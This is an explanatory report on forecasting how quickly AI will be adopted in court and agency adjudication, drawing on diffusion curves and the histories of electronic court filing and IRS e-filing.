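# Forecasting how quickly AI will enter courts and public administration

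## What is being forecast and how adoption is measured

Adjudication means deciding a particular person's or organisation's case under legal rules. A judge adjudicates when she orders a landlord to return a deposit, and so does a government office when it decides whether someone will get unemployment benefits. Courts and government bodies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work, for tasks ranging from copying data off a form to proposing who should win. Forecasting how fast AI will spread, and whether it will be limited to paperwork or go on to decide cases alone, first requires defining "AI", "use" and "deciding".

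### Courts, agencies and the rest of government

Lawyers call the second kind of work agency adjudication. In *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a primer for the US Congress, Harrington and Sheffner (2021) describe it as a legally binding act by which an agency settles a particular claim or dispute between named parties. They contrast it with rulemaking, in which an agency writes a regulation for everybody. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, lists benefits, licences, grants, patents and similar rights, and penalties among the matters agencies decide.

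Some agency adjudication looks like a trial. Immigration courts, for example, which are part of the US Department of Justice, hear evidence from two opposing sides. By contrast, Harrington and Sheffner note that the State Department handles millions of visa applications a year through short interviews with few procedural protections. According to ACUS's *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023), the law requires no evidentiary hearing in a vast number of federal adjudications. An AI system that could take over a visa interview would still be far from able to take over a murder trial, so a single date for "AI adjudication" would be nearly meaningless.

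Other public administration covers government work that doesn't decide anyone's case, such as telling a caller which day the bins go out. The line between this work and deciding cases is sometimes unclear. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, tested the chatbots of American unemployment agencies and found that most gave general information, while Indiana's gave a user an incorrect answer about whether her own earnings met the requirements. A 2021 US Department of Labor letter reserves such personal advice for civil servants.

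*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) divides the work of courts into core judicial functions such as legal research and drafting, court management, and dealings with the public. A headline about AI "in the courts" may therefore refer only to an administrative task such as routing files.

### Rule-based automation and AI

Governments used computers to make official decisions long before chatbots existed. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by how they work, beginning with hand-coded ones, whose rules people write out in full. Its examples are the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California. Legal scholars were already describing coding errors in such platforms in 2008. In this kind of system, called rule-based automation, a program given the rule "refuse when earnings in the period fall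 below the minimum" applies it identically every time and does not learn from the cases it processes.

Machine learning systems derive their rules from past data. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model trained on old child-welfare records scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect. Nobody set the weight of each fact by hand. An expert can still read the weights off this model, but doing so becomes impractical with larger models.

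Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, also learns from data, but it produces new text or other content. Ferrari and colleagues stress that such a model samples from probabilities, which matters for legal work because the same request can bring different answers on different days, and some answers will be plausible but false. Rystrøm and colleagues add agentic systems, which take a series of actions towards a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies.

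Scholars disagree about whether systems that follow hand-coded rules count as AI. The definition affects the date of adoption, because benefits offices have used such systems for decades but began using systems that learned from data only recently. It is safer to count the two separately and to reserve "AI" for systems that learned from data.

### Five levels of use

A disputed unemployment claim shows how much of a decision AI can take over. In the American process Ho and colleagues describe, the worker tells a state agency why the job ended. An adjudicator then checks whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of her own. The employer may object that she quit or was dismissed for cause. When the accounts conflict, the adjudicator has to gather more facts, which can take weeks. Either side can appeal the decision to an administrative law judge.

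Suppose Ms Hall packed boxes in a warehouse. She says her employer cut the night shift and sent her home. Her employer says it offered her day shifts and she stopped turning up. The file contains a rota, thirty text messages and two conflicting statements.

1. **Clerical use.** Software reads Ms Hall's form, enters the dates in the case management system (the software in which an agency registers, tracks and schedules its cases) and sends the warehouse a questionnaire. The adjudicator does everything else.
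2. **Research and summary.** AI turns the messages and the rota into a chronology, marks the points of conflict and finds the state's rule on quitting for good cause. The adjudicator reads this, decides, and writes the decision.
3. **Drafting.** The adjudicator concludes that the warehouse never seriously offered day shifts. AI writes that conclusion up with reasons, and she corrects and signs it.
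4. **Reviewed decision.** AI weighs the evidence first and proposes that Ms Hall is eligible. The adjudicator checks the case, then confirms or overturns the proposal.
5. **Unreviewed decision.** AI sends the determination to Ms Hall and the warehouse. No official looks at it unless one of them appeals.

A use of AI counts as a reviewed decision rather than drafting when the AI reaches an outcome before the human does. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that New York's court system draws the same line in its interim AI policy, which lets judges delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. If a product picks the winner and the judge then edits the prose, that is a reviewed decision, even if the product is called a "drafting assistant".

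The next boundary depends on whether a human checks each case. Where officials check one file in twenty, the other nineteen count as unreviewed. A weakness of the scheme is that a hurried check still counts, even though an official under pressure to clear a backlog may approve whatever the machine produces. Measuring how often people catch the errors requires experiments.

A single system can also be at different levels for different outcomes. Wisconsin used a machine-learning model on unemployment claims that its agency had put on hold. According to Ho and colleagues, the model either released a claim for payment or left it for staff. Apparently, the only decisions it made without review were in claimants' favour.

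*AI Jurisprudence* uses a different scale, sorting judges into AI-Assisted, AI-Led and AI-Automated. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a general scale by Morris and colleagues, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as a fully autonomous agent and ties the higher levels to advances in capability. That tie is misleading for courts and agencies, because a crude program may decide cases alone while a very capable model may only type up forms. A 2012 US Department of Labor handbook already described states where an automated system ruled on whether claimants were available for work, using only their own answers and no adjudicator. The handbook required that the "facts must lead to only one conclusion" and that a human step in otherwise.

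Ms Hall's file fails that test because its facts support two conclusions. Hand-written rules are of little use in such a case. A language model will still produce an answer with reasons, so the upper levels are now a real possibility for contested cases as well as simple ones.

### Why one question has many answers

Measured AI adoption depends on whether courts, judges or cases are counted. In a hypothetical country with 100 courts, ten judges in each, and equal caseloads, one judge in each of 60 courts uses a chatbot in one case out of twenty. AI has then reached 60% of courts, 6% of judges and 0.3% of cases, and a newspaper could report any of these figures under the same headline. The share of cases can also far exceed the share of courts, for example if one very large court hears a third of a country's cases and uses an AI tool in all of them.

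The level of use that counts as adoption matters as much as the unit being counted. A judge who has asked a chatbot one question has tried AI. Routine use means using it every week in ordinary work. Use is compulsory when a law or an administrative order (a mandate) requires it. Ferrari and colleagues separate private use by individual judges from deployment by the institution. Surveys can detect private use if judges admit to it, while contracts, budgets and training programmes provide evidence of deployment by a court.

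Combining three units, three thresholds and five levels gives forty-five versions of the question "when will AI enter the courts?", not counting questions about agencies. Four milestones narrow this to questions specific enough to forecast. Each milestone applies to one country and one calendar year, and counts only AI that learned from data. None counts pilots, which are limited trials in some offices or case types before any decision on general use.

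1. **Weekly use.** At least half of the country's sitting judges use generative AI every working week for research, summary or drafting in their own cases. A survey of a random sample of judges, or the courts' usage logs, can settle it.
2. **Routine drafting.** AI writes the first draft of at least half of the written judgments that the country's courts issue. This needs court records, because judges' recollections would be too loose.
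3. **Agency decisions.** In at least one type of agency case with 10,000 or more decisions a year, AI proposes or issues the outcome in at least half of the cases.
4. **Unreviewed judgments.** The country's courts issue at least 1,000 binding judgments in contested cases that AI decided and that no human examined before they took effect.

The thresholds are conventions. A half is easy to recognise, and a minimum of 1,000 judgments keeps a single demonstration from counting as a change in the system. The milestones for judges' weekly use and drafting can be reached gradually, one judge at a time. But a legislature could permit unreviewed judgments in a single session or forbid them permanently, so a gradual adoption curve is a poor guide to when that milestone will be reached.

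### The S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a group of possible users over time. Plotted against the years, the share of users usually traces an S: slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the ceiling. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where p(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, with 1 standing for everyone who ever will. The midpoint t0 is the date at which half of them have adopted. The growth rate k sets how steep the curve is.

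k is easier to understand through the odds, the ratio of adopters to those yet to adopt. The formula makes the odds equal to e^(k(t − t0)), so they multiply by e^k every year. At 10% adoption the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high. The time from 10% to 90%, called the 10-to-90 time, is therefore ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k. If k is 0.5 a year, this is just under nine years, and doubling k halves it.

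*Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) describes one mechanism that produces this shape. If people take up a technology after meeting someone who already uses it, the number of new adopters depends on the number of users multiplied by the number of non-users. That product is small at the start, when there are few users to learn from, and small again at the end, when few people remain to persuade. The model starts from the first users rather than from the invention.

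When news reaches everyone at once from an outside source, the adoption curve is steepest on the first day and flattens from then on, unlike the curve produced by word of mouth. A mandate may act more like such news, which is a reason to measure the speed of compulsory and voluntary adoption separately.

The formula also assumes that k stays constant. Hartman, Mallick and Talukdar (2012) call this assumption unrealistic in *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* and let the rate vary over a product's life. In their data, cellular phones were slow to take off and then accelerated rapidly after the early 1990s, while home computers started earlier and grew more gradually.

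Economists have measured the speed of adoption by the steepness of the logistic curve since the 1950s. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) points out that this measure compares badly across technologies with different maximum levels of adoption, because it describes how each technology approaches its own maximum. The paper instead measures the time taken to cover a fixed range, such as from 10% to 30% adoption.

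The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. For example, two adoption curves might both have k at 0.5, with one levelling off at 100% of cases and reaching its midpoint in year 10, and the other levelling off at 30% and reaching its midpoint about two and a half years earlier. In year 4 they would be at 4.7% and 4.3%, a gap that few surveys could detect, but in year 12 they would be at 73% and 27%. For AI in adjudication, the ceiling may be a legal one and may differ from level to level, so a 10-to-90 time means little without a stated ceiling.

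### Reference classes and back-tests

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers comparable to the one in question. *Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2012) used the historical record as a reference class for projections of future energy growth, and found a consistent relationship in that record between how much a technology grew and how long the growth took. For courts, the main historical comparison is electronic filing, the submission of documents online instead of on paper. A forecaster who chose consumer chatbots instead would probably get a much earlier date from the same formula.

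A back-test applies a forecasting method to old data and compares its predictions with what happened. For example, one could fit the curve to only the first five years of an electronic filing record and check how far the predicted midpoint is from the actual one. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is if every record comes from a technology that succeeded, because a forecaster in year five would not have known which technologies would stall.

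## How electronic filing and case management spread through courts

Courts have been moving from paper to electronic filing (e-filing) for about thirty years. Some have finished and others have stalled. The record is useful for forecasting AI in courts because the same clerks and judges had to adopt the new technology within the same budgets, and because it includes failures as well as successes. The comparison is limited because e-filing changes how a document reaches a judge, and nobody had to worry that the software might get the law wrong.

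The counts also measure different things, so they shouldn't be plotted on one graph. American federal figures count courts that switched on a system, American state figures mostly count states or counties where lawyers are allowed to use one, and Brazil counts cases.

### The US federal courts

On 3 January 1996, a Detroit law firm electronically filed a complaint in a maritime asbestos case in Cleveland, Ohio. *Electronic Filing Comes to State and Federal Courts* (Apple, 1996) describes this as the first pilot of its kind in the federal courts, which had been experimenting with the idea since 1988. The Cleveland court had good reason to go first because it received tens of thousands of asbestos cases a year, with about 100 parties in each, so one motion could require a hundred envelopes (Greenwood and Bockweg, 2012, *Insights to Building a Successful E-Filing Case Management Service*).

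The software grew into a system called Case Management/Electronic Case Files, or CM/ECF. To file a document, a lawyer saves it as a PDF, logs in to the court's website with a court-issued password, types in a few facts about the case and attaches the file. The system records the document on the docket, the court's running index of everything that happens in a case, and emails the other parties. CM/ECF also replaced the courts' old case management systems, so a court that adopted it had to convert its existing records and retrain its staff.

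The counts for specific dates come from a memo to senior judges, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Case Management/Electronic Case Files* (2005), and from two U.S. Courts fact sheets, both titled *Case Management/Electronic Case Files (CM/ECF)* (2004 and 2008). The table covers the 94 district courts, which are the general trial courts, and the bankruptcy courts, which also numbered about 94.

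| Date | District courts on the system | Bankruptcy courts on the system | Share of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 1 | 0 | under 1% |
| 2000 | – | – | 7% (14 pilot courts) |
| October 2004 | 53 | 77 | 69% |
| November 2005 | 84 | 91 | 93% |
| June 2008 | 94 | 93 | 99% |

The system reached 7% of these courts after nearly five years of prototypes and pilots, and 93% after another five. A forecaster in 2000 would have had almost no data to fit a curve to. Adoption sped up because the judiciary decided to roll the system out nationally, starting that year. The rollout reached the bankruptcy courts in early 2001 and the district courts in May 2002.

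Even this programme ran behind its own schedule. The judiciary expected the bankruptcy rollout to take two or three years, but 16 bankruptcy courts were still installing the system after more than three and a half years. According to the 2005 memo, installation would be virtually complete in all courts, including the courts of appeals, by late 2006. Officially, 99% of federal courts were on the system in June 2008, but only nine of the thirteen courts of appeals were. The last of them, the Federal Circuit, joined in May 2012, according to a 2013 article by the law firm Stoll Keenon Ogden.

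Electronic filing also lagged behind installation of the system. According to the October 2004 fact sheet, 11 of the 130 district and bankruptcy courts on the system did not accept electronic filings. In August 2005 lawyers made 1.6 million of the 4.6 million docket entries, while the software generated nearly 1 million automatically. In many district courts lawyers made about 40% of the entries, although almost nine in ten district courts counted as adopters by then. The 40% figure somewhat understates e-filing, because docket entries include judges' orders, which lawyers don't file. E-filing was further along in bankruptcy courts, where lawyers opened 125,000 of that month's 152,000 new cases themselves.

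### Why one office and one system helped

Each court needed about ten months to install the system. Installing it in one court at a time would have taken more than 150 years, so the speed of the rollout depended on how many courts could do it at once. In October 2004, about fifty were doing so. A central body, the Administrative Office, set each court's dates for installation, testing, data conversion, training and going live, with some flexibility for local circumstances. It also sent each new court a mentor from a court that already used the system, so new courts could learn from earlier experience, which in Ohio went back to 1996.

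Greenwood and Bockweg, who managed the project, also attribute its success to early choices. A team of about five people with long experience of court automation built the first versions, and four or five courts of each type tested them on real cases. Development began with civil and bankruptcy cases, which were numerous and posed only modest legal and constitutional obstacles. Greenwood and Bockweg say that many court projects elsewhere started with criminal cases and appeals instead.

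In 1995 no one knew which standard for digital signatures would be adopted, so rather than wait, the team temporarily treated a login and password as a signature. This was still the practice in 2012, with no known case of a filer disowning a document. Courts could also adapt the shared system to their own needs. A typical federal court has 400 to 500 types of docket entry, and local staff could change the templates for them without a programmer's help.

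Part of the money came from fees that Congress let the courts charge the public for viewing records online, on condition that they spent the income on public access and on CM/ECF itself. Courts that volunteered to adopt the system early sometimes got extra staff and equipment.

This is an insiders' account of a success, and it has no comparison group. David Schanker, an outsider who helped set up e-filing in Wisconsin's courts, gave similar reasons: a central administrative body, a willingness to copy what worked in online commerce, and a simple, flexible design. The federal courts also had an advantage unrelated to management, because most of their filing is done by lawyers, who file often enough to learn a system. State courts deal with many people who have no lawyer. The National Center for State Courts' *E-Filing Must Support the Self-Represented* (2011) reports that 66% of cases in Minnesota's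 courts involved people without a lawyer, as did 81% of family cases. E-filing is harder to require of these people than of law firms, which can be ordered to buy equipment such as scanners, because a court can hardly turn away a tenant who doesn't have a scanner.

### US state courts

State courts began electronic filing in the same month as Cleveland. On 17 January 1996, a local law firm electronically filed a motor accident case in Prince George's County, Maryland. The pilot covered two types of case and involved 33 lawyers and three judges, in a courthouse that received 42,000 cases a year. A private consulting firm supplied the hardware and software. The court's analysts counted 122 steps in a typical foreclosure case on paper and 97 with e-filing. Maryland finished extending its current system statewide in May 2024, 28 years after the pilot began, according to Raftery (2024) of the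 National Center for State Courts, a research body that advises state judiciaries. The state had changed software in between.

*American State Appellate Court Technology Diffusion* (Hanson, 2005) was an early attempt to describe how such technology spreads. Hanson used published accounts and information from court staff to trace the technologies adopted since the 1970s by appellate courts, which hear appeals rather than trials. He compared the results with the S-curve and argued that a new technology takes off once a critical mass of three to five courts has adopted it and can vouch for it to the rest.

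By 2005, he found, only two innovations had reached practically all state appellate courts: automated docketing and websites. Docketing had needed two decades or more, and in some states the supreme court was still keeping its docket by hand well after the intermediate appeals court below it had automated. E-filing was at the bottom of the curve. Hanson described two working examples, both voluntary:

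- The appeals court in Tucson, Arizona, began in 1998 with the public defender and the state attorney general's local office. By 2005 lawyers were filing electronically in 60% of its cases.
- North Carolina's supreme court began in 1999 and its court of appeals joined in 2001. By 2005 about 25% of briefs arrived electronically.

The study is better evidence on those two courts than on the S-curve. Its curve is a sketch without dates or numbers, and Hanson gives no yearly count of adopting courts that could show whether three to five was the tipping point. He thought Nevada and Florida, which were then planning their own systems, might supply the critical mass. Delehanty, Llanes and colleagues (2014) note in *Enhancing Efficiencies in the Appellate Process Through Technology* that Florida's supreme court made e-filing mandatory in 2013. That was at least eight years after planning began, and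 letters to the court still had to be sent on paper.

E-filing was much less established than surveys of the time suggested. In 2009 the National Center for State Courts found that more than 60% of states had some form of e-filing or planned to offer it within a year. Stoll Keenon Ogden found that these state programmes amounted to one or two pilots, or to more established systems in only the most populous places. Responses from more than 100 courts and court systems show that paper and manual work remained even where e-filing worked (National Center for State Courts, 2009). Clerks still reviewed every electronic submission, only half of the courts let anyone start a case electronically, and many had not yet made the electronic version their official record. Courts named a lack of money and technical staff as the main obstacles.

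Some states also used e-filing much more than the average. In Connecticut, people filed 87% of simple civil cases and 50% of complex ones electronically in 2009. A survey that records only whether a state has e-filing would count Connecticut the same as a state with e-filing in one pilot county.

*Courts Plunge into the Digital Age* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2014) reported that by late 2014 every state had some kind of project and at least two dozen had statewide e-filing for lawyers. In July 2022, *Self-represented efiling* (National Center for State Courts, 2022) listed 24 states with statewide e-filing in their trial courts, 25 with partial coverage and one, Oklahoma, with none. Indiana and Idaho went statewide between those dates, so the similar totals reflect different definitions rather than a lack of progress. The 2022 list counts Texas as partial, for example, although all 254 of its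 counties were using e-filing by January 2016. A third definition, a single portal through which anyone can file in any general trial court in the state, gave a count of 36 in December 2024, including territories and Washington, D.C. Together, these counts support only the conclusion that e-filing is now available in most states but coverage is still incomplete. North Carolina, whose appeals courts were pioneers, had reached 49 of its 100 counties.

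### People without lawyers came last

Early e-filing systems served law firms in large lawsuits, and later ones served courts that needed to save money after the 2008 recession. Designers often overlooked people representing themselves, who were the largest group of users in state courts. In 2004 the American Bar Association had urged courts to consider these users, but vendors preferred to build for the customers who brought in the most fees.

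In 2022 eight states still barred self-represented people from e-filing in their trial courts, including Missouri and Kansas, which otherwise counted as statewide adopters. In Hanson's two examples from years earlier, Tucson also barred self-represented people from e-filing, while North Carolina allowed it. At least seven states in 2022 had some way to e-file and pay in cash, which matters to people without a bank account.

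Electronic filing was available in every federal district court, but not always to people representing themselves. *United States District Courts' Local Rules and Procedures on Electronic Filing* (Reagan, 2025) sorted the rules of all 94 courts. Twenty-nine, almost a third, generally prohibited self-represented people from filing electronically, and 54 made them ask for permission. Ten generally allowed it, and one, in northern Texas, generally required it.

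Federal courts may soon give people without lawyers wider access to electronic filing. In June 2026 a rules committee of the Judicial Conference (2026), the federal judiciary's policy-making body, unanimously approved proposals to do this, and the Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments* (2026) opened them to public comment on 14 August. The version for appeals would presume that people without lawyers may use the system. A court could set reasonable conditions, but it could not bar them all unless it made reasonable exceptions or offered another electronic route. If the proposals are adopted, the rule will take effect more than thirty years after the first electronic filing in Cleveland.

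### Brazil's count of cases

Brazil's series is the most useful because it counts cases. A 2006 law gave the country's courts a general legal basis for handling cases electronically. From 2009, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, recorded the share of new cases that arrived in electronic form. CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2023* (2023) covers 91 judicial bodies, every part of the judiciary except the Supreme Federal Court and the council itself.

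| Year | New cases filed electronically |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 11.2% |
| 2010 | 13.2% |
| 2011 | 18.4% |
| 2012 | 20.3% |
| 2013 | 30.4% |
| 2014 | 45.3% |
| 2015 | 56.3% |
| 2016 | 69.6% |
| 2017 | 79.7% |
| 2018 | 84.8% |
| 2019 | 90.3% |
| 2020 | 96.1% |
| 2021 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | 99.0% |

The share of new cases filed electronically followed something close to an S-curve. It rose by about nine percentage points in the three years to 2012, by fifteen in 2014 alone, and more slowly again after 2017. It went from about a tenth in 2009, three years after the law, to nine-tenths in 2019. The pandemic can explain little of the rise, because only a tenth of new cases were still on paper when it began.

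Pending cases moved to electronic files more slowly than new ones. At the end of 2022, 99% of new cases were electronic, compared with 87.3% of pending cases. New cases had passed that lower level around the end of 2018, so pending cases were about four years behind. Of the 81.4 million pending cases, the remaining 12.7%, or roughly ten million, were still on paper. AI that summarises case files would have missed all of these because it can read only electronic files.

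CNJ also reports that the paper cases still in the system have lasted almost 11 years on average, against three and a half for electronic ones. Most of the difference is probably due to which cases remain on paper rather than to the software. Hardly anyone had opened a paper case for several years, so any case still on paper in 2022 was almost certain to be old, and the easy ones had already closed.

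Once nearly everything was electronic, the next step, handling whole cases remotely, spread faster. In 2020 the council created an optional scheme under which a court unit handles every step of a case remotely, and by 2022, 79% of first-instance units had joined. The share of units is a much weaker measure than the share of cases, because a unit that has joined may still hold many hearings in person. Still, two years is very quick for a court reform, and this one would have been hard to manage with paper files.

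### Late programmes in England and Germany

England and Wales tried to change far more at once than the American federal team, which had left criminal cases until later. In 2016 HM Courts & Tribunals Service, the agency that runs the courts there, began a four-year reform programme covering civil, family, criminal and tribunal cases, at an expected cost of over £1 billion. In 2018 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that the timetable had stretched to six years, expected costs had risen and expected savings had shrunk. After several more delays, the programme closed in March 2025, about five years late, at a cost of around £1.3 billion. One of its hardest parts was Common Platform, a new case management system for the criminal courts. Auditors found in 2023 that it had put extra pressure on the staff using it.

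A 2017 German statute required courts to keep their files electronically from 1 January 2026, which gave them more than eight years to prepare. Lawyers have had to file electronically since January 2022, but many courts went on to print those filings because their own files were still on paper. Germany's sixteen states run most of the courts, and groups of states developed separate systems for electronic files. In late 2025 the legislature let the federal government and the states postpone the change until the start of 2027 for courts that weren't ready.

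### What separated fast systems from slow ones

Central control helps, but it cannot fully explain how quickly courts adopted these systems. The American federal courts and the English courts both had a central office, yet the federal courts moved quickly once the rollout began and the English courts finished five years late. The difference was that by 2001 the federal office had a working system, five years of use in real courts and a procedure it could repeat, while the English programme was still designing many of its systems after its timetable had started.

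Making e-filing compulsory seems to affect how much it is used more than whether it is available. Even among the successful voluntary schemes, Tucson's reached only 60% of cases after seven years and North Carolina's only 25% of briefs after six. The Texas Supreme Court mandated e-filing in civil cases in December 2012, and the National Center for State Courts' *State Court E-Filing Project Links and Status* (2016) shows every county using it by January 2016. By then, lawyers in 62 counties could no longer file on paper, and the other counties were to follow by July. Texas also changed who paid. Delehanty and colleagues explain that a fee on each electronic filing gives people a reason to stay on paper, and that Texas removed this reason by charging a fee on every case instead.

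A mandate works only on people who can comply. Germany could require lawyers to submit documents electronically years before its courts could keep electronic files. Texas had a filing system ready and added its counties in stages.

How long a pilot had been running was a poor guide to when everyone else would follow:

| Courts | Early stage | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| US federal district courts | first filing, January 1996 | all 94 courts by June 2008 |
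| Maryland trial courts | first pilot, January 1996 | statewide in May 2024 |
| Kentucky trial courts | project begun, December 2013 | all 120 counties by November 2015 |
| North Carolina trial courts | pilot in 4 counties, January 2016 | 49 of 100 counties in December 2024 |
| Oklahoma trial courts | 1 or 2 pilot counties planned for late 2016 | no e-filing in July 2022 |

Kentucky's two years and Maryland's 28 are not quite comparable. Kentucky started when the software was mature and other states had already made the mistakes. Its two years are also counted from a decision to cover the whole state, while Maryland's 28 are counted from an experiment in one courthouse. This difference in starting points accounts for much of the spread in the table. The federal courts took about five years to reach nine-tenths of their trial-level courts if counted from the start of the national rollout in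 2001, and almost ten if counted from the earlier start in Cleveland.

Five court systems and a handful of states are too few to separate the effects of central control, mandates, funding and who files. These advantages also tended to occur together, with the federal courts having nearly all of them and many state courts having none. Schanker attributed much of the delay in the states to the lack of someone in the right job who was willing to push the project through, a factor that no dataset records.

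## How digital public services spread through government

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has a longer record of moving away from paper than the courts have. That record includes an official target and official forecasts, so we can check how well people at the time judged the pace. A tax return is also a kind of case, which the IRS accepts, corrects or holds for review. About two in three returns end in a refund.

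### From 25,000 tax returns to nearly all of them

The IRS received its first electronic returns in 1986, from five tax preparers in Cincinnati, Raleigh-Durham and Phoenix. According to a history by the IRS (2011), a preparer telephoned the Cincinnati service centre, where an employee plugged the phone into a modem by hand and then carried the resulting tape to another computer. To confirm receipt, the employee phoned the preparer and ran the process in reverse. The pilot took in 25,000 simple returns, all claiming refunds. The service opened nationwide in 1990 and received 4.2 million returns that year.

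| Year | Individual tax returns filed electronically |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 3.7% |
| 1995 | 10.2% |
| 1998 | 20.1% |
| 2001 | 31.1% |
| 2004 | 47.0% |
| 2006 | 54.5% |
| 2007 | 57.5% |
| 2008 | about 58% |
| 2010 | about 70% |
| 2011 | 77.8% |
| 2012 | 80.4% |
| 2015 | nearly 90% |
| 2026 | about 98% |

The figures up to 2006 come from the *Advancing E-file Study Phase 1 Report* (2008), which the non-profit MITRE Corporation wrote for the IRS. Those for 2007 and 2008 come from the *Electronic Filing 2008 Annual Report to Congress* (2009) by the IRS Oversight Board, which then supervised the agency. The 2010 figure is from *E-Filing Tax Returns* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The next two are from the 2012 and 2013 editions of the *Annual Report to Congress* by ETAAC, a group of outside experts who advise the IRS on electronic filing. The last two are from CPA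 Practice Advisor (2015) and the National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), who heads an independent office inside the IRS.

Some sources give slightly higher figures of 60% for 2008, 79% for 2011 and 81% for 2012. Part of the difference is due to timing, because people who file after the April deadline use paper more often, so a count taken in spring is about three points higher than the full-year figure. The 2008 rate is also artificially low because more than 14 million people who don't normally file sent in a return that year, nearly all on paper, to claim a one-off stimulus payment. Without them, the rate would have been about 63%, based on the Oversight Board's figures.

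Electronic filing took about twenty years to go from 10% to 90% of American tax returns, roughly twice as long as in Brazil's courts. Brazil had an easier start because its lawyers already worked online in 2009, when its count begins, whereas few American households had an internet connection in 1995.

The number of individual returns filed electronically with the IRS also fell once, from more than 14 million in 1994 to 11.8 million in 1995. MITRE attributes the poor results of those years to management, saying that several offices shared responsibility for the programme and that their inconsistent policies strained relations with the companies that transmitted the returns. A forecaster in 1995 could reasonably have concluded that electronic filing had peaked at about one return in eight.

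### The 1998 target

In 1998 Congress adopted a policy that electronic filing should be easier than paper filing and the method taxpayers prefer. It set the IRS a goal of receiving at least 80% of returns electronically by 2007. The same law, as quoted by the IRS Oversight Board (2002), also set a goal that all returns prepared on a computer be filed electronically by 2003.

To go from 20% to 80% in nine years, the share of tax returns filed electronically had to rise by 6.7 percentage points a year, but it rose by about 4.2. According to the IRS Oversight Board's *Electronic Filing Annual Report to Congress* (2003), advisers warned early on that the first 50 million electronic filers had been easy to attract compared with the 60 million or more still needed.

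Lack of computers was not the main obstacle to electronic tax filing. The IRS Oversight Board's *Electronic Filing 2006 Annual Report to Congress* (2007) estimates that people prepared well over 85% of the 2006 returns on a computer, but filed only about 63% of those electronically. They printed and mailed the rest, and IRS staff retyped the figures. MITRE reports that paid preparers used a computer for 99% of their returns but filed only 67% electronically.

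Many taxpayers saw little reason to take the last step of filing electronically. Tax software companies often charged extra for it, though two of the largest dropped the fee in 2008. In a 2006 survey, nearly half of those who had filed on paper said they weren't comfortable filing electronically. An IRS employee who marketed the system in its early days recalled that most tax preparers thought it was a plot to gather information for audits.

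The IRS made it harder to move people off paper returns in 2005, when it closed TeleFile, a service that let people with simple returns file by telephone. TeleFile had 3.3 million users that year, and the IRS estimated that more than half of them went back to paper. After years of growth, the number of electronic returns from people who did their own taxes fell from 20.4 million to 20.3 million. Federal law also prohibited the IRS from requiring individuals to file electronically.

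Whether the IRS missed the target depends on which returns count. The law referred to "tax and information returns", and information returns are the forms on which employers, banks and others report what they have paid people. MITRE puts the electronic share at 88% in 2006 when these are included, so the IRS had met the goal as literally worded a year early. The agency counted only individual income tax returns, which passed 80% in 2012, five years late. In 2007 the Oversight Board approved a broader goal of 80% by 2012 for all major returns from individuals, businesses and tax-exempt organisations. The IRS missed that goal too, reaching 70.7%. A forecast that "80% of returns will be electronic by 2007" could therefore have been judged right or wrong, depending on which returns were counted.

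### What the 2009 mandate changed

Congress partly lifted the prohibition in November 2009 by requiring anyone paid to prepare more than ten individual, estate or trust returns a year to file them electronically. The IRS applied the requirement to preparers with 100 or more returns in 2011 and to those with 11 or more in 2012.

Tax preparers were the obvious group for an electronic filing mandate because a few of them handled so many returns. In 2006 they still filed about 28 million returns on paper. The IRS Oversight Board published estimates that a mandate for preparers with more than 1,000 returns each would affect about 11,000 preparers and convert seven million returns to electronic filing. Lowering the threshold to 100 would affect 124,000 preparers and convert nearly 25 million returns. By the time the federal mandate arrived, many preparers had already switched, some because their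 state required electronic filing for state returns.

In 2011 the share of tax preparers' returns filed electronically rose by about 11 percentage points, to 89%. The share for people who did their own taxes rose by about seven points, to 71%, although the e-filing mandate didn't apply to them. If the preparers' share would have risen seven points anyway, the mandate added only about four.

That comparison probably understates its effect, because preparers had fewer paper returns left to convert. The ratio of electronic to paper returns grew by a factor of about 2.3 among preparers and 1.4 among everyone else. Neither calculation isolates the effect, because the IRS had also just stopped mailing paper forms to taxpayers, which officials thought had pushed some people online. GAO notes that the agency hadn't analysed the causes of the growth.

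Tax law gave the IRS no power to fine a preparer who ignored the mandate, and a client could still insist on paper. By June 2011 preparers had submitted 1.5 million forms explaining why they hadn't filed a return electronically, and 82% cited the client's choice. The law mostly made electronic filing the default. The overall electronic filing rate rose by about eight points in 2011 and by less than three in 2012, when the mandate reached the smaller firms.

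### How the official forecasts turned out

Officials published two forecasts before the mandate. The first, in the IRS Oversight Board's *Annual Report to Congress Electronic Filing* (2005), fitted a straight line to data from 1999 to 2005 and extended it. The Board said growth had been very linear and expected it to stay linear below 80%.

The IRS made the second forecast in December 2007, and it appears in the *Advancing E-file* study. It used a diffusion model, which assumes adoption follows an S-curve. The forecast deliberately excluded pending legislation, so it is a baseline that assumes no change in policy.

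| Year | Straight line, 2005 | Diffusion model, 2007 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 55.7% | – | 54.5% |
| 2007 | 60.5% | – | 57.5% |
| 2008 | 65.3% | – | about 58% |
| 2009 | 70.1% | 65% | 69% |
| 2010 | 74.9% | 67% | about 70% |
| 2011 | 79.6% | 69% | 77.8% |
| 2012 | – | 71% | 80.4% |
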